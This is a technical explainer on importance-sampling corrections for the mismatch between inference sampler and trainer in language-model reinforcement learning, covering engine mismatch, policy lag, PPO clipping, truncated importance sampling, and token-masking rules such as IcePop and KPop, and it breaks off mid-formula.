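# Importance sampling corrections for off-policy mismatch in language-model reinforcement learning

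## Why the training data comes from a different distribution

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to fit chat models to human preferences and to train models on mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools, where a program can often check the result. The model's own answers are the training data, and the standard mathematics of the method assumes that they come from exactly the model that the optimiser is about to change.

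Real systems break that assumption. Generating text quickly and computing gradients are different engineering problems, so most developers use a separate program for each. The *sampler* is the inference engine that generates the responses, such as vLLM or SGLang, together with the weights it currently holds. The *trainer* is the training framework that computes the gradients and updates the weights, such as Megatron or FSDP. Given the same preceding text, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and they differ more when the sampler holds older weights. Throughout, q is the sampler's distribution and p is the trainer's.

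Importance sampling corrects for data from the wrong distribution by weighting each sample by p/q, its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it was drawn from. Because these ratios can become very large, practitioners cap them (*truncation*) or discard samples whose ratio falls outside an allowed range (*masking*). Practitioners disagree about whether to apply the ratio to single tokens or whole responses, and about whether to reweight at all.

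### One training step

A training step starts from a prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem. The sampler writes several responses, drawing each token at random from q. A grader then gives each complete response y a reward R(y), for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting this mean from each reward gives each correct response an *advantage* of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. The trainer then changes the weights to make every token of the correct responses somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less likely. If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

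Earlier systems usually trained a second network, a critic, to predict an answer's expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dropped the critic and computed the baseline from the group of responses instead. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that many later systems omit.

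### Why the gradient needs the trainer's own samples

The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, J = Σ p(y) R(y), where the sum runs over every possible response. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y).

Nobody can evaluate a sum over all possible texts, and in this form it is not an average that sampling could estimate. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the usual way out. By the chain rule, ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), and so

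∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y) = E_p[R(y) ∇log p(y)].

This is the *policy gradient* (the "policy" is the model, viewed as a distribution over actions). The factor p(y) is now the weight of each response in an average. Sampling responses from p applies this weight automatically, because likelier responses appear more often, so the plain mean of R(y) ∇log p(y) over the batch estimates the gradient. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on its *prefix* (the prompt and all earlier tokens). The gradient is therefore a sum with one term per token, and the gradient of a single token's log-probability is called that token's *score*.

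If the responses come from q, the same mean converges to Σ q(y) R(y) ∇log p(y). This is no longer the gradient of the expected reward, because the responses are sampled from q but the scores are computed under p. If the sampler never changes, it is the gradient of a kind of imitation objective. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that with rewards of 1 and 0, the update reduces to ordinary supervised training on the sampler's successful answers.

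The argument for subtracting a baseline depends on the same condition. Subtracting a constant b from every reward changes the expected gradient by −b · E_p[∇log p(y)], which is zero because E_p[∇log p(y)] = Σ ∇p(y), the gradient of a sum that always equals one. The baseline therefore reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. (A group mean includes the response's own reward, but according to Marek and Ryabinin this only scales the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G for a group of G responses.) When responses are sampled from q, the mean of ∇log p(y) is generally not zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the direction of the update, even though the constant carries no information about which answer was better.

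### Engine mismatch

Two correct programs with identical weights can still produce different results because floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits. Each addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. Marek and Ryabinin illustrate this with a 4-bit format whose positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. In that format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, since both sums are exact. But 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2, because the format has no 2.5 and both additions round down to 2. The 16-bit format bf16, common in training, has the same problem with larger numbers. For example, (1 + 1) + 256 gives 258, but 1 + (1 + 256) gives 256.

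Computing a token's probability takes a great many such additions, and the two programs order them differently. The sampler generates one token at a time for a changing set of requests, while the trainer processes whole responses in parallel, so the same low-level GPU routine, or *kernel*, receives inputs of different shapes and sums them in a different order. The software may also choose another kernel when the batch size, hardware or number format changes, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. An inference engine can thus return different results for the same input, depending on which other requests it is processing. Some kernels give the same results regardless of the batch, but Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* that engineers often switch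 them off to gain speed. Many developers also run the sampler in 8-bit arithmetic or lower to save time and memory, which increases the difference further. *Engine mismatch* is the resulting difference between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities at identical weights.

Mixture-of-experts models amplify the mismatch between the inference and training programs. Each layer of such a model holds many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends every token to the few experts with the highest scores. When two experts nearly tie for the last place, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token, and the output can then differ substantially. Ma and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, about 20 million tokens, and ran the same text through Megatron. About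 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of the tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, was about 0.0015 per token between the two programs, against 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no router. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two between the programs were roughly ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model.

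### Policy lag

*Policy lag* is the mismatch that arises when the sampler uses older weights than the trainer. Even a system that stops to synchronise after every batch usually has some lag. Zheng and colleagues describe the common practice of generating one large batch, splitting it into mini-batches, and updating the weights after each. With four mini-batches, the last update uses responses generated with weights that are three updates old.

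Asynchronous systems accept far more lag in exchange for speed. Generating a batch takes as long as its longest response, and response times can vary widely. In agentic coding, where a model uses tools to complete a programming task, some episodes finish in minutes and others run for hours or days. Waiting for the slowest one would leave expensive hardware idle, so developers run the sampler and the trainer at the same time and periodically copy the new weights to the sampler. *Stale but Stable* (2026) copies them every n updates in its experiments. If new weights arrive in the middle of a response, the sampler uses them for the remaining tokens, so a single response can come from several versions of the model.

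Copying the weights removes policy lag but not engine mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists a few other discrepancies that are unrelated to either and can be fixed with careful bookkeeping. Top-p sampling excludes unlikely tokens, so the distribution a token is drawn from differs from the one the sampler reports. Decoding a response to text and retokenizing it can produce a different token sequence. A system that filters responses by their reward, or postpones the long ones, trains on a batch that is no longer a fair sample of q.

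### Three probabilities for one token

To tell the two sources apart, one needs a third probability beside q and p. For a token already drawn, the three are:

| Symbol | Program that computes it | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| q | sampler | those that generated the token |
| p_old | trainer | those that generated the token |
| p | trainer | the current ones |

The *token ratio* p/q compares the trainer now with the sampler then. Dividing and multiplying by p_old splits it:

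p/q = (p/p_old) × (p_old/q).

The factor p/p_old compares the trainer's probabilities after and before the weight updates, so it contains only policy lag. In p_old/q, the trainer and sampler use the same weights, so this factor contains only engine mismatch. The token ratio p/q is exactly the product of the two factors, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms, which is the form Li and colleagues use. Suppose the sampler drew a token with probability 0.50, and the trainer gives it 0.45 at the same weights and 0.54 after some updates. The engine factor is 0.9, the lag factor is 1.2, and the token ratio is 1.08. The token ratio is closer to one than either factor, so a ratio near one does not prove that both sources are small.

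In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts affects both factors. Zheng and colleagues include this choice explicitly in the formula, so the engine factor includes differences in how the two programs route a token, and the lag factor includes changes in routing as the weights change.

The sampler can log q as it writes, and the trainer computes p during its update, so only p_old needs extra work. verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, offers two ways to handle this, which Li (2025) describes in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*. Under *recomputation*, the trainer makes an extra pass over the finished responses to compute p_old before it starts updating. Under *bypass*, the system skips that pass and uses the sampler's logged value as p_old. Bypass is faster, but it merges the two factors into the single ratio p/q.

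Recomputation yields the true p_old only while the trainer still has the weights that generated the response. In an asynchronous system, the trainer has often updated its weights by then, so a pass at the start of the update returns the probability under some intermediate version. The identity still holds because the recomputed probability cancels, but the factor that should contain only engine mismatch now also contains part of the lag. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (Guan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares three exact remedies. A system can store snapshots of past weights and reload them, which takes memory and time. It can keep a separate copy of the model just to compute old probabilities. Or it can interrupt generation before each update and evaluate the unfinished responses while the old weights are still in place.

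A substitute that needs fewer resources is to blend the logged q with the current p and use the blend as p_old. Guan and colleagues prove that this recovers no information about the real p_old, because a limit on the ratio of p to the blend is only a different limit on p/q. For example, with an even blend of the log-probabilities, that ratio is the square root of p/q, so limiting it to 1.2 limits p/q to 1.44, regardless of how much of the mismatch comes from lag and how much from engine error. Their own low-resource option is a moving average of past weights, which they present as an approximation.

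### Reweighting and its cost

Importance sampling rests on one line of algebra. For any function f of a response,

E_p[f(y)] = Σ p(y) f(y) = Σ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y)) · f(y) = E_q[(p(y)/q(y)) f(y)],

provided that q gives some probability to every response that p can produce. With f(y) = R(y) ∇log p(y), the right-hand side is the exact policy gradient, estimated from the sampler's data. The weight p(y)/q(y) is the *sequence ratio*, the product of all the token ratios in the response. Text that comes from outside the model, such as the output of a tool, drops out of it: Li shows that the environment's own probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

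The trainer must treat the importance weight as a constant when it differentiates a loss made of weight times log-probability. Otherwise the gradient includes a second term, the log-probability times the gradient of the weight, which does not belong to the policy gradient.

The identity holds on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be far from that average. If p gives a token a probability of 1% and q gives it 0.01%, its ratio is 100. A batch of 1,000 draws at that prefix will most likely not contain the token, so the estimate leaves it out. When the token does appear, its contribution to the weight update is multiplied by 100. The estimate is correct on average because these rare, large corrections make up for the many batches in which the token never appears.

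The *effective sample size* measures this loss. For weights r that average one, it is 1/E_q[r²], the share of the batch that still counts after weighting. It equals one when all the ratios are one. In the example above, with the remaining 99% of p spread in proportion over the sampler's other tokens, E_q[r²] is 1.98 and the effective sample size is about one half. In practice this value is estimated from the batch, so the estimate can be too high when a rare token has a large weight. A batch that happens to miss that token would show nearly equal weights and an effective sample size close to one.

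The variance of the sequence ratio grows quickly with response length. Suppose the squared token ratio averages 1.01 at every prefix, which gives an effective sample size of about 99% of the data for each token. Over a 500-token response, the squared sequence ratio averages 1.01 to the power of 500, or about 145, and the effective sample size falls below 1% of the responses. Marek and Ryabinin write that unbounded ratios are unstable in training, so the methods in use bound them and accept some bias.

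### The PPO clip

Most training code already contained a probability ratio with limits on it, and it is easy to mistake that device for a correction of the mismatch. It comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to take several gradient steps on each batch of data, and found that doing so with the plain policy gradient often led to destructively large changes. Their objective for one action, with A the advantage and r = p/p_old, is

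min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function replaces any r outside the two limits by the nearer limit, and ε is typically 0.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39, a figure that one disastrous environment dragged below zero.

The clip zeroes a token's gradient when the advantage A is positive and r exceeds 1 + ε, or when A is negative and r is below 1 − ε. Otherwise, the token keeps its full gradient with weight r. GRPO uses the same rule with its group advantages.

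PPO's clipping makes sense for ratios that the updates produce. In PPO's original setting, one program both samples and trains, so every ratio equals one at the start of a batch and clipping has no effect on the first step. A token with a positive advantage then becomes more likely with each step, until its ratio reaches 1.2 and clipping removes its gradient. A token whose ratio has moved against its advantage keeps its gradient, because the next step will tend to bring the ratio back.

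Engine mismatch moves ratios away from one before any update, in both directions and regardless of the advantage. Stopping a token's gradient does not reduce the gap between the two programs, and a one-sided rule lets half of the outliers through. Guan and colleagues conclude that engine mismatch needs a symmetric band around one, with its own width, and that a single threshold for both sources of mismatch will be either too strict to allow learning or too loose to be safe.

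Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) resolved this confusion of roles while studying PPO's sensitivity to batch size. Their paper, *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, separates the policy that anchors the clip from the policy that generated the data. Its *decoupled* PPO clips the ratio p/p_old to limit the size of the update and applies p_old/q outside the clip as an importance weight. Under bypass, the clip acts on p/q directly, so a separate weight would apply the same correction twice. Li warns against clipping p/p_old and leaving out q, which omits the engine factor from the loss and treats the responses as if the trainer had generated them.

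### A response of five tokens

We can compare the rules on a response of five tokens with ratios p/q of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 6.0 and 1.0. The sampler and the trainer assign nearly the same probabilities to every token except the fourth. The sampler drew that token with a probability of 1%, and the trainer now gives it 6%. If we treat the ratios as a batch of five weights, their effective sample size is almost exactly 2.5, so the mismatch on one token roughly halves it.

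With bypass and ε = 0.2, the PPO clip removes the fourth token if the response has a positive advantage and keeps the other four. If the advantage is negative, the fourth token stays and counts with six times the normal weight, unless the software adds an upper bound for this case, as verl does at 3. With recomputation, the outcome depends on what caused the ratio of 6.0. If policy lag caused it, p_old is 1%, so the ratio inside the clip is still 6.0 and the clip acts as it does with bypass. If engine mismatch caused it, p_old is already 6%, so the ratio inside the clip is 1.0 and the clip has no effect on the token.

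## The case for weighting each token

The most direct way to correct a mismatched token is to multiply its gradient by its own ratio p/q, capped so that no single token can dominate the batch. The idea spread after Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that vLLM, the sampler, and FSDP, the trainer, gave to the same tokens with identical weights of Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model (one without experts or routers). For some tokens, vLLM returned a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. An uncorrected update includes the full gradient for such a token, while multiplying by a ratio of zero removes it.

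Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) first suspected vLLM and patched it in two places, as they describe in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*. One patch made vLLM return the adjusted probabilities it drew tokens from, which their version did not report. The other raised the precision of the model's last layer, which scores every possible next token, to 32 bits. Both patches helped, but a gap remained. The team measured the gap on 512 samples from a mathematics training set. The largest gap within a response grew when the two programs divided the model among GPUs in more dissimilar ways. It also grew with response length, though a longer response would contain a more extreme token even if the typical error stayed the same.

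### Truncated importance sampling

Their correction, *truncated importance sampling* (TIS), leaves both programs as they are and changes the update. For each token, the trainer divides p by the logged q, replaces any result above a cap C by C, and treats the result as a constant. It then multiplies the token's score by this weight and by the response's advantage A. The response contributes

Σ min(p/q, C) · A · ∇log p

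to the update, where the sum runs over its tokens. The cap works only from above. A token with a ratio of 0.1 keeps a weight of 0.1, since a small weight cannot destabilise the update.

When the system recomputes p_old, TIS becomes decoupled PPO with a cap on the outer weight, min(p_old/q, C). *QaRL* (2026), a method for training with low-precision samplers, applies the same engine factor outside the clip.

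For the five-token response with ratios of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 6.0 and 1.0, a cap of 2 changes only the fourth weight, from 6.0 to 2.0. The effective sample size rises from 2.5 tokens to about 4.5. The fourth token still contributes to the gradient whether the response was right or wrong, and it counts twice as much as a token to which the two programs give the same probability.

The cap introduces a bias. The sampler draws the fourth token 1% of the time, so with a weight of 2 the token counts as if it had a probability of 2%, while the trainer gives it 6%.

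### Truncation before language models

The cap comes from a statistics paper, *Truncated Importance Sampling* (Ionides, 2008), which proposed it for estimates whose variance is very large or infinite because the sampling distribution gives too little probability to some outcomes. Ionides showed that bias comes only from outcomes whose target probability exceeds the cap times their sampling probability, and that the bias depends on the excess. For the fourth token, the excess is 6% − 2 × 1%, or 4 percentage points. In return, the cap guarantees that the variance of an average over n samples is at most the cap times E_p[f²]/n, where f is the quantity being averaged and p is the target distribution.

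Ionides recommended a cap that grows with the square root of the sample size, so that bias and variance both approach zero as the sample grows. Language-model trainers typically use a fixed cap, such as 2 or 5, so a larger batch reduces the variance but not the bias.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) brought truncation to large-scale reinforcement learning with *IMPALA*, a DeepMind system for training agents on video games and three-dimensional mazes. Many machines played with slightly old copies of the agent while a central learner updated it, so the system had policy lag by design. Its correction, V-trace, caps the ratio at each action. For a simplified case in which a table can store the value of every state, Espeholt and colleagues showed that V-trace evaluates an agent between the old one and the new one, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to min(p, Cq). If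 no other token at that position has a ratio above 2, this intermediate distribution gives the fourth token a probability of about 2.1%. A lower cap moves the distribution towards the sampler, and a higher one moves it towards the trainer.

V-trace weights the current action and also adjusts its critic's estimates of future reward, using a second set of capped ratios multiplied together over the later actions. TIS adopts only the weight on the current action.

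### Results in training

Yao and colleagues tested TIS on Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has a looser upper clip. The sampler and trainer both used 16-bit arithmetic, so the mismatch was only what arises in ordinary training. TIS improved the model's accuracy on competition mathematics, but the benefit depended on the size of the mismatch. TIS did not reliably help a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for which the two programs differed less, though it did no harm. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Yao and colleagues thought the mismatch might be negligible even for the 32-billion-parameter model.

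They also compared TIS with alternatives by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with PPO. Only TIS worked consistently. Recomputation without any q in the loss could lead to *entropy collapse*, in which the model's choices narrow until it hardly explores. Putting p/q inside the PPO clip, as bypass does, stopped the gradients of some tokens on the first step, before the trainer's weights had changed. An uncapped ratio outside the clip amplified the noise in the gradient and made training unstable. This last result supports the cap as well as the weight, since training was unstable even though the uncapped ratio is the version with no per-token bias.

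Widening the mismatch on purpose is a harder test of the correction. Generating responses takes about 70% of training time in the 32-billion-parameter setting, according to Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), so doubling the sampler's speed would shorten a training step by about a third. Their FlashRL package runs the sampler in 8-bit arithmetic, either integer (INT8) or floating-point (FP8), while the trainer stays at 16 bits. Without correction, accuracy fell well below that of a run with a 16-bit sampler. With TIS, the INT8 run on Qwen2.5-32B matched a 16-bit run that also used TIS, and it beat a 16-bit run without TIS, which had an uncorrected mismatch of its own.

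The verl documentation shows the same pattern for Qwen3-8B-Base with an FP8 sampler. Accuracy followed that of the 16-bit run when TIS was used with a cap of 2, but dropped clearly without TIS. FP8 made generation only about 12% faster, or 18% with newer GPU software.

Later systems with 8-bit samplers mostly kept the token weight, with adjustments. *FP8-RL* (2026) truncates or masks the weights to control variance. *AIS* (2026) confirms that TIS stabilises FP8 training but finds it limiting to correct every batch equally strongly. It keeps the cap and adds a coefficient, recomputed for each batch, that sets how much of the correction to apply. *QuRL* (2026) adapts the clipping range to the gap between the full-precision and quantised models, which its developers consider essential for preventing collapse in long runs. That work makes it doubtful that a fixed cap is enough for every model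 and length of training.

### Truncating the weight and clipping the objective

A cap on a weight resembles the PPO clip, but the two have different gradients. When a token has a positive advantage A and a ratio r above the limit C, the PPO clip has the trainer differentiate min(r, C) · A, which equals the constant C · A, so the token contributes no gradient. With a capped weight, the trainer holds min(r, C) fixed and multiplies it by A · log p. The gradient is then C · A · ∇log p, so the token still contributes, but with a limited weight.

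The distinction matters most for rare tokens. With ε = 0.2, the PPO clip stops pushing up the probability of a token that started at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token that started at 90% can never reach the limit, because 1.2 times 90% is more than 100%. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from MiniMax, describes this problem for words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where the model starts to re-examine its reasoning. Before this training, the model gave these words low probabilities. Their ratios tended to exceed the limit after the first update on a batch, and the clip then excluded them from later updates. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch, so these tokens missed most of the training. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, worked less well in this setting.

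MiniMax's alternative, CISPO, caps the weight but sets no effective lower limit on it, and keeps every token's gradient. On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, in half as many training steps. It also outperformed GRPO. CISPO's ratio is p/p_old, so the experiment concerns policy lag. MiniMax dealt with engine mismatch separately, by raising numerical precision.

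The comparison favours keeping the gradients of rare tokens but does not show that a cap alone is always safe. When MiniMax later trained its model on longer outputs, the ends of responses degenerated into garbled text. The company attributed this to wrong answers growing longer much faster than right ones and filling the final positions with negative gradients. One of its remedies was to lower CISPO's cap. *MiniMax-M1* also gives a general formula that multiplies the capped weight by an optional mask, which can reproduce PPO's rule for dropping tokens. A trainer can therefore use the cap and the mask together, as the Qwen team at Alibaba did in its experiments.

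### A first-order approximation

The reward belongs to a whole response, and the exact correction is the sequence ratio. Zheng and colleagues, the Qwen team, offer a justification for using token ratios anyway. They write the token ratio at position t as 1 + δ_t, where δ_t is its deviation from one. The sequence ratio of a response with T tokens is then

(1 + δ_1)(1 + δ_2) … (1 + δ_T) = 1 + Σ δ_t + products of two or more deviations.

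If the deviations are small, their products are smaller still, and dropping them gives

J ≈ E_q[R(y) (1 + Σ δ_t)].

Only δ_t depends on the trainer's weights, and its gradient is the gradient of the token ratio, (p/q) ∇log p. Differentiating therefore gives

∇J ≈ E_q[R(y) Σ (p/q) ∇log p],

which is the token-weighted policy gradient without its cap. In this sense the token-level objective is a first-order approximation to the expected reward of whole responses.

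The approximation is accurate only when p is close to q. Because the token ratio is the product of an engine factor and a lag factor, Zheng and colleagues conclude that engine mismatch and policy lag must both be small. How small depends on the length of the response. If a response has 1,000 tokens and every token ratio is 1.0001, the sequence ratio is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. If every token ratio is 1.01, the sequence ratio is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, so their effects partly cancel, but a tolerance that is safe for one token can still be far too loose for a long response.

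The argument is weaker for the gradient than for the objective. In the exact gradient, the sequence ratio multiplies every score, so to first order each score has the weight 1 + Σ δ_t, which includes the deviations of all tokens. In the token-level gradient, each score has the weight 1 + δ_t, which includes only its own token's deviation. For a 1,000-token response, that is one deviation out of a thousand, compared with none in an uncorrected update, so the expansion alone gives little reason to use the token weight.

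But the deviation it keeps has a special role. For any given prefix,

E_q[(p/q) ∇log p] = Σ p ∇log p = 0,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. The weighted score averages zero, just as it does when the trainer generates its own data, so subtracting a baseline is harmless again. The cap disturbs this only to the extent that it cuts off probability. So at each prefix that the sampler reached, the token weight corrects the choice of the next token exactly, apart from the cap.

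A per-token weight does not correct for how often the sampler reaches the prefix before that token. In the five-token example, the last token has a ratio of 1.0, so TIS gives it a weight of 1.0. But the first four ratios multiply to 5.94, so the trainer would reach this prefix almost six times as often as the sampler does. The weights on early tokens also leave out the mismatch in later tokens, even though the reward depends on the continuation the sampler generated. An exact correction would give all five tokens the sequence ratio of 5.94. Li and Liu (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, consider the resulting bias tolerable when it comes only from model updates limited by clipping, but intolerable when the mismatch is large and has several sources.

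### The Qwen experiments

Zheng and colleagues tested their account on a mixture-of-experts model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using 4,096 mathematics problems and rewards of 0 or 1. As a stress test, they ran the sampler in FP8 and the trainer in 16-bit arithmetic. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per response. The algorithm, MiniRL, adds a group-mean baseline, the token ratio p/q capped at 5, and a PPO-style mask that drops tokens according to p/p_old to a plain policy gradient.

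The first set of runs made one update per batch, so the ratio reflected only engine mismatch. Training with the weight was stable and reached the best scores on three competition benchmarks, while training without it collapsed quickly and the model's entropy dropped sharply. A third version kept the weight but divided each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, and was stable but scored lower. Zheng and colleagues read these results as support for their theory, since neither altered version still approximates the true objective.

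This is the clearest evidence for the token weight, because the system had no lag and the two main runs differed only in whether they corrected the engine mismatch. Forcing the trainer to use the sampler's expert choices brought the two programs' probabilities closer together, but a run with this change and no weight still failed rapidly, which further supports the weight. The experiment does not show that the first-order expansion explains the weight's success, because a weight that restores the zero average of the score would also be expected to prevent such a failure.

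The second set of runs introduced lag by splitting each batch into two, four or eight mini-batches. The weight alone was no longer enough. With two or four mini-batches, training collapsed early if the trainer either left out the PPO-style mask or didn't fix expert choices. Zheng and colleagues take this as a warning about CISPO, which drops no tokens.

That verdict goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The Qwen run without the mask capped each weight at 5, and the sampler's 8-bit arithmetic and the routers added further mismatch. MiniMax's comparison used a dense model and a tuned cap on p/p_old. The two results are compatible if a capped weight can handle lag in a dense model but not lag combined with unstable routing. Neither paper tests that directly. Among the Qwen runs that stayed stable, peak performance was similar with and without lag, so the corrections mainly determined whether a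 run stayed stable long enough to reach that peak.

### Does the ratio reward the wrong tokens?

*When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects to how token ratios distribute updates when all tokens in a response share one advantage. In classical PPO, each action has its own advantage, and the ratio corrects for how often that action occurs. In GRPO, every token of a correct answer has the same advantage, so the ratio alone determines which tokens get larger updates. Tokens that have already become more likely have high ratios and gain even more, while those that have become less likely have low ratios and recover slowly. In the paper's example, a token in a correct answer has dropped from a probability of 0.9 to 0.1, so its weight is 1/9, although the answer was rewarded and the model should produce the token more often.

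They first removed the ratios from GRPO by setting every weight to one. On Qwen3-4B, final accuracy was about the same, entropy fell more slowly and the model repeated itself less. Next they gave every token in a correct response that response's average ratio, which made training smoother and improved accuracy over GRPO. Their method, ASPO, inverts the ratio for tokens with a positive advantage and leaves it unchanged for tokens with a negative one. The token in the example would therefore have a weight of 9 before capping. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, ASPO scored 65.0 against GRPO's 61.6 on Qwen3-4B, and 71.8 against 68.8 on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

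The example criticizes importance sampling without accounting for how often the token appears in the data. In 1,000 draws at that prefix, the old model produces the token about 900 times. With a weight of 1/9, those count as about 100 occurrences, which is how many the current model would produce on average. With a weight of 9, they would count as about 8,100. The correction is still meaningful when all tokens in a response share one advantage. A single response cannot show which token earned the reward, but over many responses a helpful token appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, and the policy gradient relies on that average. Wang and colleagues object that an unlikely but useful token recovers slowly, but this is a property of the policy gradient itself and would remain if the trainer generated all its own data. ASPO is better understood as a different training objective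 that uses the ratio to speed up learning of such tokens.

Their experiments are harder to dismiss, and the run that dropped GRPO's usual ratio, p/p_old, bears most directly on the case for token weights. With four mini-batches per batch, the ratio averaged about 1.0004, and correcting each token for such mild lag did not improve final accuracy. The Qwen team's run without a weight collapsed under a different kind of mismatch, between an 8-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer, which GRPO's ratio does not measure.

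## Where to cut extreme token weights

Rules for extreme token weights differ in which tokens they count as extreme and in whether they shrink those tokens' weights or discard the tokens. TIS identifies extreme tokens by the ratio and shrinks their weights. Other rules discard the tokens or measure the gap between the two programs differently, and two rules can treat the same token in opposite ways.

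### Discarding tokens outside an interval

The Ling team at Ant Group discards outliers with a rule called IcePop. Let k be the engine factor p_old/q. In *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, the team gives each token the weight

k if 0.5 ≤ k ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise.

This weight multiplies the PPO objective, which still clips p/p_old. Unlike the PPO clip, the mask applies to both high and low ratios regardless of the advantage.

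In the five-token example, with ratios of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 6.0 and 1.0, the interval masks the fourth token if engine mismatch caused its ratio. The other weights don't change, and the effective sample size rises from 2.5 tokens to almost 4. But the mask adds more bias than a cap would. A cap of 2 makes the fourth token count as if its probability were 2% instead of 6%, while the mask makes it count as if it never occurred. If policy lag caused the ratio, k is 1.0, so only the PPO clip can act on the token.

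Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced IcePop in a blog post, argue that accuracy may plateau under TIS. The Ring-1T report attributes this to tokens whose weights TIS shrinks but does not remove, because their small disturbances build up over training. The report also gives a theorem that the KL divergence between the programs grows by at least a constant factor with every update once it passes a threshold. However, the proof assumes most of this conclusion, since it takes as given that the error in the update widens the gap in proportion to the gap's current size.

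On Ring-mini-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, uncorrected GRPO collapsed after 180 to 200 steps. TIS and IcePop both remained stable for 600 steps, so the argument for discarding tokens, as IcePop does, depends on accuracy. IcePop improved the model's 63% score on AIME 2025 by more than 14% and finished about 6% ahead of TIS in relative terms. It masked only one or two tokens per thousand, but these tended to come from positions where the model spread its probability over several continuations, so the mask removed some of the choices that matter most for exploration.

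When the Ling team lowered the upper limit from 5 to 2, training became unstable immediately, but it stayed stable when they lowered the lower limit to 0.4, according to the Ring-1T report. In a later post, members of the same team describe a rapidly growing gap between the programs with the interval from 0.4 to 5, which they call narrower although it is wider. The two accounts conflict, so the evidence on the lower limit is weak.

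Other models have nonetheless adopted IcePop. The model card of *Ring-2.6-1T*, a successor to Ring-1T, lists it as part of asynchronous training. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), the report on a small model that reads text in images, describes a version that averages the loss over the tokens it keeps and skips the update if it keeps none.

### Measuring the gap in probability

In the later post, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduce a replacement for IcePop. They noticed that IcePop masked fewer tokens as training went on, even though the gap between the programs kept widening, and concluded that a fixed interval masks too many unlikely tokens.

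No probability exceeds 1, so the ratio p/q can be above 5 only if q is below 0.2, and below 0.5 only if p is below 0.5. If the sampler and the trainer both give a token a probability above 50%, its ratio therefore stays within the interval. For example, IcePop keeps a token with a probability of 99.9% in the sampler and 55% in the trainer, because its ratio is 0.55.

Guo and colleagues' rule, KPop, reduces each prediction to two outcomes, the sampled token or any other token. The KL divergence between the two programs is then

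KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

KPop computes this divergence in both directions and masks the token if the larger value exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the token keeps its weight k. With a threshold of 2, KPop masks the token with probabilities of 99.9% and 55%, because its divergence is 2.4. The fourth token in the five-token example has a divergence of only 0.06, so it keeps its full weight of 6.0.

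KPop therefore treats both tokens in the opposite way to IcePop. It also sets no upper limit on the weight. A token with a probability of 10% in the trainer and 0.01% in the sampler has a ratio of 1,000 but a divergence of only about 0.6. KPop keeps this token, even though ratios this large make the exact correction noisy.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the plain difference in probability. Their method, DPPO, keeps the token ratio p/q as the weight but sets it to zero when

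|p − q| > δ

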